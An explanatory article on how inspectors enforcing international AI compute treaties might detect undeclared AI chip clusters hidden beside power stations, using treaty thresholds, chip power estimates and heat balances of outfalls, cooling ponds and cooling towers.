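# Hidden data centers and the waste heat of power plants and industrial sites

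## Why a hidden data center might sit beside a large heat source

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers. The largest ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and draw as much electricity as a city. In the past few years, several research groups have drafted international agreements that would cap the computing any state may use for AI. The parties would want assurance that nobody was secretly running a large group of chips, so they would need a way to find hidden data centers.

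Inspectors could look for a hidden data center by its heat. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, because chips do no mechanical work and the signals leaving the building carry negligible energy. A data center that draws 10 megawatts of electricity therefore has to shed nearly 10 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs. The equipment needed to do that would be hard to overlook in an empty field, but power stations, smelters and refineries already give off tens or hundreds of megawatts of heat. A state that broke an agreement might put an undeclared cluster, a group of AI chips it should have reported, beside such a plant. An inspector would then have to distinguish the cluster's heat from the plant's own.

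*What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a rack of 72 chips that draws over 100 kilowatts on about half a square metre of floor, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws. Moving air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which must then release it outdoors. One common method uses a chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, to move the heat into a second loop of water, which a cooling tower cools by evaporation. The other blows outside air over the chiller's coils. Both methods need rows of equipment in the open air, which are clearly visible in satellite photographs of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI mentions a third method in a footnote, "pour the hot water into the river", which can harm aquatic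 life and is regulated by US law. Many power stations do this with a permit.

### What states would have to declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) sets the lowest limits on AI training of any proposal that includes numbers. It would ban any training run (the long computation that sets a model's parameters) of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps used to measure computing. It would require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the front of the field in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

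To make those limits enforceable, every set of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. *Article II*, a parallel treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing for such a halt, defines the unit as 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would therefore exceed the 16-unit threshold.

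States would have 120 days to find all such clusters, gather them into declared facilities and register them by location, type and quantity. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The appendix to the same proposal sets out a slower schedule, in which authorities are expected to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, with two years allowed for the smallest.

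Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100s because cheating with fewer is slow. The time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so a thousand H100s would need 12 days, ten thousand little more than one day, and a hundred thousand under three hours. A single undeclared cluster of moderate size could therefore undo the arrangement, however small its share of the world's chips, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), likewise includes showing that no actor has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips as a subgoal of verification.

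Other proposals set looser thresholds, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses for clusters from 10^17 operations per second and ban them from 10^19, which is about 100 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both thresholds ten times higher.

It would be easier to keep track of chips continuously than to search for hidden data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer to follow chips from the factory, where few firms are involved, "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". That works for chips that haven't been made yet, but less well for those already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so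 it is still necessary to search for the buildings.

### From chips to megawatts

An H100 chip draws 700 watts. A working cluster draws more per chip, and published conversions differ mainly in how much of that additional power they count. Epoch AI divides a data center's power into nested layers: the chips, the servers, all computing equipment including network switches, and the whole site including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and network equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each, which gives 100 MW for 100,000. This round figure is a little low for a complete site but adequate for order-of-magnitude estimates.

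A hidden data center built with newer chips could need less power than one built with ageing H100s. For its Vera Rubin generation of 2026, NVIDIA specifies a 100 MW site whose 40,000 chips perform 160 × 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 700 × 10^18 in 8-bit. An H100 performs 990 trillion and 1,979 trillion respectively, so the site is equivalent to about 162,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 354,000 in 8-bit. At that efficiency, matching 100,000 H100s would take 62 MW or 28 MW, compared with 100 MW or more for the H100s themselves. These are the manufacturer's peak figures, and real workloads fall short of them on both generations.

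The answers differ because NVIDIA put most of the improvement into low-precision arithmetic. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, puts Rubin's gain over the preceding GB200 generation at about 3.5 times in 4-bit and 8-bit operations but only 1.6 times in 16-bit. This matters for a treaty because the *Article II* text defines the H100-equivalent both by 16-bit speed and by a score that multiplies speed by the number of bits. The two definitions agree for the H100, but one Rubin chip counts as about four H100s on the first and about nine on the second, so someone would have to choose between them.

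| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Heat with H100s | Heat with Rubin chips, 16-bit count | Heat with Rubin chips, 8-bit count | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 62 MW | 28 MW | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 6.2 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 0.62 MW | 0.28 MW | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | 62 kW | 28 kW | 117 days |
| 16 | 16 kW | 10 kW | 4.5 kW | 2 years |

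The heat columns assume one kilowatt per H100 and use NVIDIA's figures for Rubin. The times come from Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips that run at half their peak speed. The hardware in the bottom row gives off about as much heat as six electric kettles. No thermal method will find it, whether or not it is beside a power station, so the search for heat concerns only the upper rows.

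The heat figures in those rows are falling. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, which halves the heat per H100-equivalent about every two years. Better training methods lower the heat further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, and they propose restricting research partly to stop this. A hidden cluster of smuggled H100s would be in the warmest column, and a cluster of new chips would be in a cooler one.

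### How large a cluster could stay hidden

In a July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, stopping new chips from leaving the supply chain unseen, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the third to fail first as clusters get smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten base much of their reasoning on cooling equipment. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres but has an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of those at or below that size, so a small building with an array of them stands out. A facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses an air-cooled chiller like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets,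 and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, a figure they take from Joshua Clymer's classifier of satellite images.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide anything. Under active concealment, they write, verifiers cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider a cluster at the top of that range difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues are more confident about detection. They think data centers of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their physical footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a large industrial host already has a large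 footprint and power draw, which could mask those of a data center. Scher and colleagues partly acknowledge this by suggesting that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that none has become a data center.

Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to estimate a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Manufacturers have made 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave on the order of a million chips with no known owner.

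This bound is too loose to help much here. A million H100s would give off about 1,000 MW of heat, and even without a production count it is doubtful that a state could hide that much in a neighbouring plant's cooling water. The bound may also be too tight in one respect, because tracing a chip to its owner does not necessarily reveal where it is, and a state that hides a cluster can enlist a company whose purchases are on record. Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites accounts for only 15% of the chips, though it is not meant to be complete.

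Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Their 10 MW figure rests on one piece of open research, which shows that detection works at that size but not that it fails at smaller sizes. They describe active concealment as under-investigated, with a highly uncertain range of outcomes, and they don't cover how rival states would check each other's enforcement. None of their facility sizes refers to a site that already discharges a lot of heat. Intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than those known publicly. Teague and colleagues studied clusters on the seabed and consider them less likely than underground sites or land sites disguised as industry, which makes the industrial case more pressing.

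### How a power station gets rid of its heat

A thermal power station uses steam to turn heat into electricity. Burning coal or gas, or splitting uranium, boils water at high pressure, and the steam drives a turbine that spins a generator. The spent steam then passes into the condenser, a heat exchanger in which cold water flows through thousands of tubes. The cold water absorbs heat from the steam without mixing with it, and the steam turns back into liquid, which pumps return to the boiler.

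Every station of this kind needs a condenser, because an engine gets work out of heat only while the heat passes from something hot to something cold. The maximum share it can convert is one minus the ratio of the cold temperature to the hot one, both measured from absolute zero. A typical reactor with steam at 285 °C and a condenser at 35 °C could convert at most about 45%, and real ones manage about a third. Coal stations with hotter steam convert roughly 35 to 45%, and the best gas stations, which use the exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, convert about 60%. A reactor that produces 1,000 MW of electricity therefore has to discard around 2,000 MW of heat, nearly all of it through the condenser.

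Power stations get rid of their waste heat in several ways. With once-through cooling, the station draws water from a river, a lake or the sea, passes it through the condenser and returns it, often about 10 °C warmer. A reactor of that size needs some 50 cubic metres a second for this, which is why such stations sit on coasts and large rivers. A cooling pond is an artificial lake, often several square kilometres across. Warm water enters at one end, loses heat to the air as it moves across, and returns to the condenser from the other end. A wet cooling tower needs far less space. Warm water trickles down through a packing while air rises past it. One or two per cent of the water evaporates, carrying away most of the heat, and the rest collects in a basin for reuse. The station replaces the evaporated water with makeup water. In dry regions some stations cool their steam with air alone, which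 makes them less efficient.

The cooling method determines where an outsider could look for extra heat. Once-through cooling carries the heat past a single point, where a thermometer and a flow meter can measure it. A cooling pond spreads it over a surface whose temperature also depends on sun and wind. A cooling tower releases it as vapour, and the most direct trace on the ground is the tower's makeup water.

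A data center gives off its heat as lukewarm water, much as a power station's condenser does, and nothing in the water shows that chips heated it. Cooling towers, transformers and heavy cables are also expected at a power station, so the mismatch between a small building and its cooling plant, which Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, is much weaker evidence there. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would add about 0.5% to the 2,000 MW thermal of a large reactor. A cluster of 100,000 would add 5%, or between 1.5% and 3% if the chips are Rubins. The question is whether an addition of that size would be detectable in the fuel used, the electricity produced or the water flowing past, and if not, how large the cluster would have to be.

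## The heat balance of a power station with an extra load

A power station running at steady output stores almost no energy. Whatever heat its fuel gives off has to leave the site at the same rate, partly as electricity and partly as heat. That gives the station's heat balance:

F = E + H

F is the heat from the fuel and H is all the heat the site releases, both in megawatts thermal. E is the electricity the station exports, in megawatts electric. A station uses some electricity itself, mainly for pumps and fans. That electricity turns into heat on the site, so H includes it.

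A second equation covers the cooling water:

Q = m × c × ΔT

The cooling water carries away heat at a rate of Q = mcΔT, in watts. Here m is the mass of water that flows past each second, in kilograms, and ΔT is the temperature rise between the intake and the outfall. The specific heat, c, is the energy that warms one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius, about 4,184 joules for fresh water. The same amount of heat can therefore leave in a large flow of slightly warmer water or a small flow of much warmer water.

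Neither equation requires knowledge of the plant's interior. Delgado's MIT thesis on power plant water use (2012) draws a boundary around the whole station and counts only what crosses it. Harris and Diehl (2019), in *Withdrawal and Consumption of Water by Thermoelectric Power Plants*, applied the same reasoning to 1,122 American plants for the US Geological Survey. They used each plant's fuel and electricity figures to estimate the heat that passed through its condenser. For once-through plants, they then used the warming of the water in the condenser to calculate how much water each plant must have drawn. An inspector could make the same calculation and look for heat that the fuel and the turbines do not explain.

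### A reactor of 3,000 MW thermal

A reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat and exports 1,000 MW of electricity releases the remaining 2,000 MW as heat. If all of this goes into fresh water that passes through once and leaves 10 °C warmer, the flow is 2,000,000,000 W ÷ (4,184 J/kg·°C × 10 °C), or about 47,800 kilograms a second. That is about 48 cubic metres a second. Seawater holds about 2% less heat per cubic metre, so a coastal station would need about 49 cubic metres a second.

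Delgado treats a rise of 10 °C as typical because most American states let a station warm its water by no more than 20 °F, about 11 °C.

Now add a cluster whose heat joins the same water. With the flow unchanged, each extra megawatt raises the outfall temperature by 0.005 °C.

| Undeclared cluster | H100s at one kilowatt each | Added temperature rise | Growth in heat discharged | Fall in exports if the host supplies the power |
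|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 0.05 °C | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 0.5 °C | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 MW | 1,000,000 | 5 °C | 50% | 100% |

The station in the bottom row would be easy to notice without a heat balance, because it no longer sells any electricity and its water leaves 15 °C warmer than it came in. To bring the rise back to 10 °C, the site would have to pump 72 cubic metres of water a second, 50% more than before.

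The cluster in the top row would probably be detectable on its own, but here it adds only a twentieth of a degree. A half per cent drop in water flow would have the same effect without a cluster. In the middle row, if the pumps moved 50 cubic metres a second instead of 48, the temperature rise would stay at 10 °C and a thermometer would show no change. Temperature readings are therefore useful only when the flow is also known.

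### If the host supplies the electricity

Suppose the reactor's own generator feeds a 100 MW cluster. The reactor still produces 3,000 MW of heat and the generator still produces as much electricity as before, but 100 MW of that electricity now goes to the chips, which turn it into heat. Electricity exports therefore fall by 10% to 900 MW, and the heat released rises by 5% to 2,100 MW. Together they still equal the reactor's 3,000 MW output.

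Anyone who compares the station's fuel use with the electricity it exports will now calculate an efficiency of 30% instead of 33%. Engineers usually express efficiency as a heat rate, the fuel heat a station uses for each kilowatt-hour it sends out. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so the heat rate is 3,600 divided by the efficiency. Here it rises 11%, from 10,800 to 12,000 kilojoules per kilowatt-hour.

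An 11% change in heat rate would be remarkable for a reactor. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects the heat rates that generating companies report for their plants at full load. In EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source*, the average for American reactors stayed between 10,429 and 10,459 British thermal units per kilowatt-hour in every year from 2014 to 2024, a spread of 0.3%. The average for coal stations moved by about 0.8% over the same period. A single station's heat rate varies more than these averages, partly because a warmer river makes the condenser less effective in summer. A 10 MW cluster would raise the reactor's heat rate by only 1%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a warm season.

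Inspectors could look at the station's own electricity use, the gap between generation and exports, where the same cluster makes a bigger proportional difference. Suppose the pumps and other equipment take 50 MW, so the generator produces 1,050 MW to export 1,000 MW. Connecting the cluster widens the gap from 50 MW to 150 MW, so the station's own use appears to triple. Even a 10 MW cluster would increase it by a fifth. Inspectors would need readings at both the generator and the grid connection, and a state would have to agree to both.

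Without the generator reading, the heat balance cannot distinguish a cluster from a worn turbine. A turbine that has lost 100 MW of output also leaves the station exporting 900 MW and discharging 2,100 MW of heat. The operator would investigate a loss that large, but a loss of 10 MW is ordinary wear or a condenser that needs cleaning. The place where the heat enters the water can also distinguish the two. A worn turbine passes more heat to the condenser, so the water warms more there, whereas a cluster's heat enters the water elsewhere on the site and the condenser still transfers 2,000 MW.

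All these figures assume that fuel use stays the same. A coal or gas station with spare capacity could burn more fuel to keep its exports level, though a reactor already at its licensed limit could not. At 33% efficiency, generating another 100 MW of electricity takes 300 MW of heat from fuel, of which the condenser discharges 200 MW. The chips turn the other 100 MW into heat as well, so the total heat discharged rises by 300 MW, or 15%. Exports would look normal, but fuel use would be 10% higher, and the increase in discharged heat would be three times as large as with constant fuel use.

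### If the power comes from outside

A cluster might instead draw its 100 MW from elsewhere. The host then carries on as before, with 3,000 MW thermal of fuel and 1,000 MW electric of exports, yet 2,100 MW of heat leaves in the water. The outputs add up to 3,100 MW against 3,000 MW of fuel. To restore the balance, an inspector has to add the imported electricity, I, to the left-hand side:

F + I = E + H

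A worn turbine cannot cause this mismatch, because converting less heat reduces the exports by exactly as much as it adds to the discharge. Heat beyond what the fuel supplies must have another source. In principle, such an excess is better evidence than a drop in efficiency, but it is about 3%, so detecting it requires the combined errors in measuring the fuel heat and the water to be smaller than that.

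The supply line is easier to find. A 100 MW cluster needs a high-voltage connection and a substation, and a grid operator would normally have records of both. But a power station already has several high-voltage lines, and a line that brings power in looks the same as one that takes power out. Inspectors would have to follow each line to its far end or read its meter.

It also matters where the cluster connects to the grid. Suppose it buys its electricity from a distant supplier but connects at the station's own switchyard, where the generator's output joins the grid. The contract does not change where the current flows, so in effect 100 MW from the generator goes to the chips next door and 900 MW leaves on the transmission lines, just as if the station were the supplier. Measurements on those lines would show exports falling by 10%. Exports stay the same only if the cluster has its own generators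 or a physically separate connection to another part of the grid. If it used its own gas turbines, it would need a pipeline instead of a power line, and the turbines' exhaust would add another hot discharge.

### Which side changes more

In the reactor example, the cluster changed both exports and discharged heat by 100 MW, which was 10% of the exports but 5% of the heat. The percentages differ because of the station's efficiency, so the gap between them varies with the kind of host.

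Call the efficiency η, the share of the fuel heat that leaves as electricity. Exports are then ηF. If all the rest goes into the cooling water, the water carries (1 − η)F. A cluster that draws a load L from the host changes the two by these proportions:

fall in exports = L ÷ (ηF)

growth in heat to water = L ÷ ((1 − η)F)

Dividing the first by the second cancels both the load and the fuel:

ratio = (1 − η) ÷ η

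At an efficiency of one third, any cluster the reactor feeds changes exports by twice the percentage that it changes the heat discharged. The two percentages are equal at 50% efficiency, and above that the heat discharged changes more. These ratios do not depend on the size of the cluster.

The ratio also equals the megawatts of heat that go into the water for every megawatt of electricity exported. A reactor discards two megawatts of heat for each megawatt it exports, so 100 MW is a larger fraction of its exports than of its waste heat.

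### Heat that goes up the chimney

In coal and gas stations, part of the waste heat never reaches the water. It leaves through the chimney, or stack, as hot gas and water vapour, and smaller amounts escape from the turbine, the generator and the pipes. If s is the share of the fuel heat lost in these ways, the water carries (1 − η − s)F and the ratio becomes:

ratio = (1 − η − s) ÷ η

The documentation for MESSAGE, a computer model of energy systems, includes an equivalent formula for the cooling a power plant needs per unit of electricity.

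For coal, Delgado finds that about 12% of the fuel heat goes up the stack. Many coal stations wash the sulphur out of their exhaust with a wet spray, which cools the gas to about 57 °C but loads it with water vapour. Without the spray, the gas leaves drier and at nearly 150 °C, but the stack loss is almost the same. Smaller losses, which Delgado puts at 3% to 5%, bring the total to between 15.9% and 17.3% of the fuel heat in the four plant designs she compares.

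She also tests the figure against operating records from Eskom, the South African power company, for 2006 to 2011. Plotted against heat rate, the stations' water withdrawals lie roughly on a straight line that reaches zero at 5,240 kilojoules per kilowatt-hour. Electricity accounts for 3,600 of that, which leaves about 1,640, or around 15% of the fuel heat, that never reached the cooling water. The agreement is encouraging, but no coal station has a heat rate near 5,240, so the result depends on extending the line well beyond the data.

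Gas combined-cycle stations, which have a gas turbine and a steam turbine, lose more of their fuel heat through the stack, about 23% in Delgado's two examples. They produce more exhaust per unit of electricity than coal stations do, and the exhaust is not cooled by a spray. The gas turbine generates roughly 70% of the electricity and needs no condenser, so only the smaller steam turbine passes heat to the water. A reactor has no stack. Delgado allows about 600 kilojoules per kilowatt-hour for its other losses, around 5% of the fuel heat, so the worked example slightly overstates the heat that goes into the river.

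*Cost and Performance Baseline for Fossil Energy Plants* (Bhattacharya, 2025) gives a US National Energy Technology Laboratory design for the newest gas plants, with an efficiency of 55.8% and an output of 1,118 MW. The table below scales every type of station to 1,000 MW of exports, then adds a 100 MW cluster that runs on the station's electricity and reduces exports by 10%.

| Host plant | Efficiency | Fuel heat | Heat to water | Growth in heat to water |
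|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US reactor | 32.7% | 3,060 MW | 1,890 MW | 5% |
| Average US coal station | 34.1% | 2,940 MW | 1,470 MW | 7% |
| Average US gas combined cycle | 45.2% | 2,210 MW | 700 MW | 14% |
| New gas combined cycle | 55.8% | 1,790 MW | 380 MW | 26% |

The first three efficiencies follow from EIA's heat rates for 2024. Delgado gives the losses as 600 kilojoules per kilowatt-hour for the reactor, 16% of the fuel heat for coal and 23% for gas. The last row is the least certain, because the 23% loss comes from older designs and a new plant may lose less. If it lost 20%, the water would carry about 430 MW and the growth would be 23%.

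Stack losses therefore lower the point of reversal to well below 50%. Exports and the heat carried off by the water change by the same proportion when the efficiency is (1 − s) ÷ 2, which is 42% for coal and 38.5% for gas. Harris and Diehl treat 44% as the highest monthly efficiency that a steam plant could plausibly report, so only the most efficient coal stations exceed their threshold, and only slightly. Gas combined-cycle stations are normally well above theirs. Exports are therefore the better place to look at a reactor or an ordinary coal station, and the water is the better place at a combined-cycle gas plant.

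The difference in temperature is larger still. A new gas-fired station that released its 380 MW of waste heat into a river, warming the water by 10 °C, would need a flow of only about 9 cubic metres a second. A 100 MW cluster would warm that flow by another 2.6 °C, five times as much as it would warm the reactor's cooling water. However, few gas-fired stations release their heat this way. According to Harris and Diehl's figures for 2015, only about 8% of the electricity from American combined-cycle plants came from stations with once-through cooling, compared with 38% for reactors. Most of the combined-cycle plants used cooling towers, so they had no warm stream to measure.

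### How far standard values go

An inspector who knew only a station's fuel and exports could use Delgado's loss shares to predict how much heat should be in the water, but the prediction would be too imprecise to reveal most clusters. For a coal station of 1,000 MW electric, the gap between loss shares of 15.9% and 17.3% is about 40 MW of heat, as much as 40,000 H100s give off. For nuclear plants, Delgado gives a general range of 4,100 to 4,420 kilojoules per kilowatt-hour for the electricity and minor losses together, which is a spread of nearly 90 MW for a station exporting 1,000 MW. Part of the spread reflects differences between designs, so a station's own test results would narrow it. Comparing a station with its own past record would cancel most of the rest, unless the cluster was already running when the record began.

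Gas-fired stations have another source of error, because engineers count the fuel's energy in two ways. Burning gas produces a lot of water vapour, and the higher heating value includes the heat in that vapour while the lower heating value leaves it out. Delgado uses the higher value. The lower one makes a gas plant look about a tenth more efficient, which is the main reason manufacturers' claims of over 60% and Bhattacharya's 55.8% can describe similar machines. If the fuel record used one convention and the efficiency figure the other, the heat balance of the new gas station would be off by about 170 MW, more than the load of the cluster the inspector was looking for.

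Measuring electricity exports avoids these problems, because meters record them precisely without an estimate of stack losses. But carbon capture equipment can reduce exports just as an undeclared cluster would, because it takes steam and electricity from the station. In Delgado's figures for one coal design, it raises the heat rate from 9,788 to 13,763 kilojoules per kilowatt-hour, so the same fuel yields 29% less electricity for export. It also raises the share of fuel heat that goes to the water from 47% to about 68%, partly because the exhaust leaves at only 32 °C and carries little heat up the stack. A hidden cluster would also send more heat to the water, but a 100 MW cluster would change both the exports and the heat by far less than carbon capture does.

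Some stations also sell heat to factories or to a town's heating network, which adds another output to the balance. Harris and Diehl note that the proportion of heat sold changes from year to year and that this changes the station's apparent efficiency. An inspector would need figures for heat sales as well as for fuel use and electricity exports. Otherwise, a drop in heat sales during a mild winter could be mistaken for a new load on the cooling water.

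## How extra heat shows in outfalls, cooling ponds and cooling towers

In the worked example, a 100 MW cluster raises the heat that a 1,000 MW reactor site discharges from 2,000 to 2,100 MW, wherever on the site the cluster stands. The readings on the site's thermometers and flow meters depend on the cooling system and on where the extra heat enters the water. In some arrangements, the instruments an operator normally watches would show no change.

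### Once-through cooling

At a station with once-through cooling, a cluster's heat could enter the cooling water before or after the condenser. The cluster could also pump its own water from the river and discharge it into the station's outgoing water. The table assumes a river at 20 °C and the worked example's flow of 47.8 cubic metres a second.

| Where the 100 MW enters | Condenser inlet | Condenser outlet | Outfall | Total flow |
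|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cluster | 20.0 °C | 30.0 °C | 30.0 °C | 47.8 m³/s |
| Ahead of the condenser | 20.5 °C | 30.5 °C | 30.5 °C | 47.8 m³/s |
| Behind the condenser | 20.0 °C | 30.0 °C | 30.5 °C | 47.8 m³/s |
| In a separate stream | 20.0 °C | 30.0 °C | 30.0 °C | 50.2 m³/s |

The water warms by 10 °C across the condenser in every row, so the two thermometers used to monitor the condenser's performance cannot reveal the cluster. Inspectors who compared the river upstream of the station with the outfall would find a rise of 10.5 °C in the second and third rows. In the last row the cluster changes no temperature, and only a measurement of the total flow would show the extra 5%.

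The position of the intake thermometer matters for the same reason. If it is downstream of where the cluster's water returns, it already reads 20.5 °C, and the calculated rise is again 10 °C.

A station's own discharge can also warm its intake, even without a cluster. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing*, a paper from the Savannah River National Laboratory, compares satellite images of the Pilgrim nuclear plant with computer simulations of the currents offshore. On some days the wind drove the discharge straight out to sea, and on others the current carried it past the intake. Garrett expects that Pilgrim's intake drew in little of it because the intake lies well below the warm surface layer, but a shallower intake might draw in more. An intake half a degree warmer than the open water is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that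 a cluster is present.

Heat added to the cooling water before it reaches the condenser also affects the turbine. Steam condenses a few degrees above the temperature of the cooling water, and that condensing temperature sets the turbine's exhaust pressure. Warmer water raises the exhaust pressure, so the steam does less work in the turbine. When steam condenses at around 35 °C, a half-degree rise in that temperature raises the exhaust pressure by about 3%. Dirty condenser tubes also raise the exhaust pressure.

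*The influence of condenser cooling water temperature on the thermal efficiency*, a modelling study of a nuclear plant, estimates that the plant loses 0.444% of its output for each degree the cooling water warms between 15 and 30 °C. Utility Dive, a trade publication, cites a 2018 University College London estimate of 0.4% to 0.7% per degree for thermal stations generally. World Nuclear Association's *Cooling Power Plants* implies a smaller effect of 0.2% per degree, based on its figure that a given plant would produce 1% more on Turkey's Black Sea coast than on the Mediterranean coast, where the water averages 5 °C warmer.

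On these figures, 100 MW of heat added ahead of the condenser reduces the 1,000 MW example plant's output by 1 to 3.5 MW, with a middle estimate of about 2.2 MW. When the river warms from 15 to 30 °C between spring and summer, the plant loses about 67 MW. Nobody would find the cluster from lost turbine output, but an inspector who already suspected one could check whether the exhaust pressure was consistent with the river temperature.

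### Cooling ponds

A pond has no fixed discharge temperature. Its surface warms until it sheds heat to the air as fast as the station supplies it. For a pond that mixes completely, the balance is:

Q = K × A × θ

Q is the station's heat, A is the pond's area, and θ is how many degrees the station warms the water. K is the extra heat that each square metre gives off per degree of warming, through evaporation, radiation and contact with the air. It depends on wind and temperature, and 40 watts is a reasonable middle value. At that value, one square kilometre gives off 40 MW per degree, so 2,000 MW warms a pond of 10 square kilometres by 5 °C, and another 100 MW adds 0.25 °C.

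Real ponds don't mix completely. Engineers build dikes to make the water travel a long way from the outfall back to the intake, so that it cools on the journey. In the ideal case, where each parcel of water moves along without mixing with the next, the water at the intake stays warmer than a natural lake by:

θ = ΔT ÷ (e^r − 1), with r = K × A ÷ (m × c)

Here ΔT is how much the station warms the water on each pass, and m × c is the flow multiplied by the specific heat, about 200 MW per degree in the worked example. The cluster raises ΔT from 10 to 10.5 °C, so everything proportional to it grows by 5%. A real pond falls between the two cases.

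| Pond area | Extra warming at the intake, no mixing | Extra warming at the intake, full mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km² | 0.29 °C | 0.50 °C |
| 10 km² | 0.08 °C | 0.25 °C |
| 14 km² | 0.03 °C | 0.18 °C |

The pond in the last row is about the size of the cooling lagoons at the North Anna nuclear station in Virginia. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (BREDL), which has filed objections to the station's water permit, gave their area in 2007 as 3,400 acres. The intake temperature would barely change at a pond that large, but it could rise by half a degree at a small one. That rise would reduce the turbine's output about as much as heat added directly ahead of a river station's condenser.

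Even half a degree of warming would be hard to attribute to a cluster, because a sunny or calm week changes a pond's temperature by more than that. A pond five metres deep also takes about six days to make two-thirds of any temperature adjustment, so a cluster that started up overnight would warm it gradually over a fortnight, while the weather was also changing its temperature.

Water level is no better an indicator. If about half the extra heat leaves by evaporation, 100 MW evaporates an additional 20 litres a second, which lowers a pond of 10 square kilometres by less than 0.2 millimetres a day, compared with several millimetres from natural evaporation on a summer day. The best place to measure temperature is the hot end, where all the heat arrives and the pond has not yet lost any of it. The added temperature rise there is 0.5 °C, as at a river station, provided the cluster's heat enters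 upstream of the thermometer.

### Wet cooling towers

Engineers describe a cooling tower's performance with two temperature differences. The range is the difference between the hot water entering the tower and the cooled water leaving it, and it corresponds to the temperature rise at a river-cooled power station. The approach is the difference between the cooled water and the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that water can reach by evaporating into the surrounding air. A thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it measures the wet-bulb temperature. Dry air has a low wet-bulb temperature even when it is hot, so towers work well in deserts.

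For example, a tower with a range of 10 °C and an approach of 8 °C takes in water at 43 °C and cools it to 33 °C when the wet-bulb temperature is 25 °C. If the cluster adds 100 MW to the same circuit at the same flow, the range grows to 10.5 °C. The approach also widens, because a tower with unchanged airflow can shed more heat only if its water is warmer. The average water temperature is 13 °C above the wet-bulb temperature, and that gap has to widen by roughly 5%, or about 0.6 °C, to shed 5% more heat. The cooled water therefore returns to the condenser about 0.3 to 0.4 °C warmer, which reduces the turbine's output by about 1.5 MW. If the tower has idle fans, the operator can switch them on as needed to hold the temperature steady, and the extra load then shows up as higher electricity use by the fans.

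Evaporation leaves a clearer trace. Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30 °C takes 2.43 million joules, so if evaporation carried off all of the cluster's 100 MW it would take:

100,000,000 W ÷ 2,430,000 J/kg ≈ 41 kg/s

That is 41 litres a second, or about 3,600 cubic metres a day. The reactor's own 2,000 MW would evaporate 823 litres a second. Both figures are upper limits, because part of the heat warms the air passing through the tower, and that part is considerable in cold weather. Diehl, Harris and colleagues (2013), in *Methods for estimating water consumption for thermoelectric power plants*, allowed for this at 1,284 American plants by multiplying each condenser's heat by a ratio of evaporation to heat that varies with local conditions. They treated towers separately from ponds, lakes and rivers.

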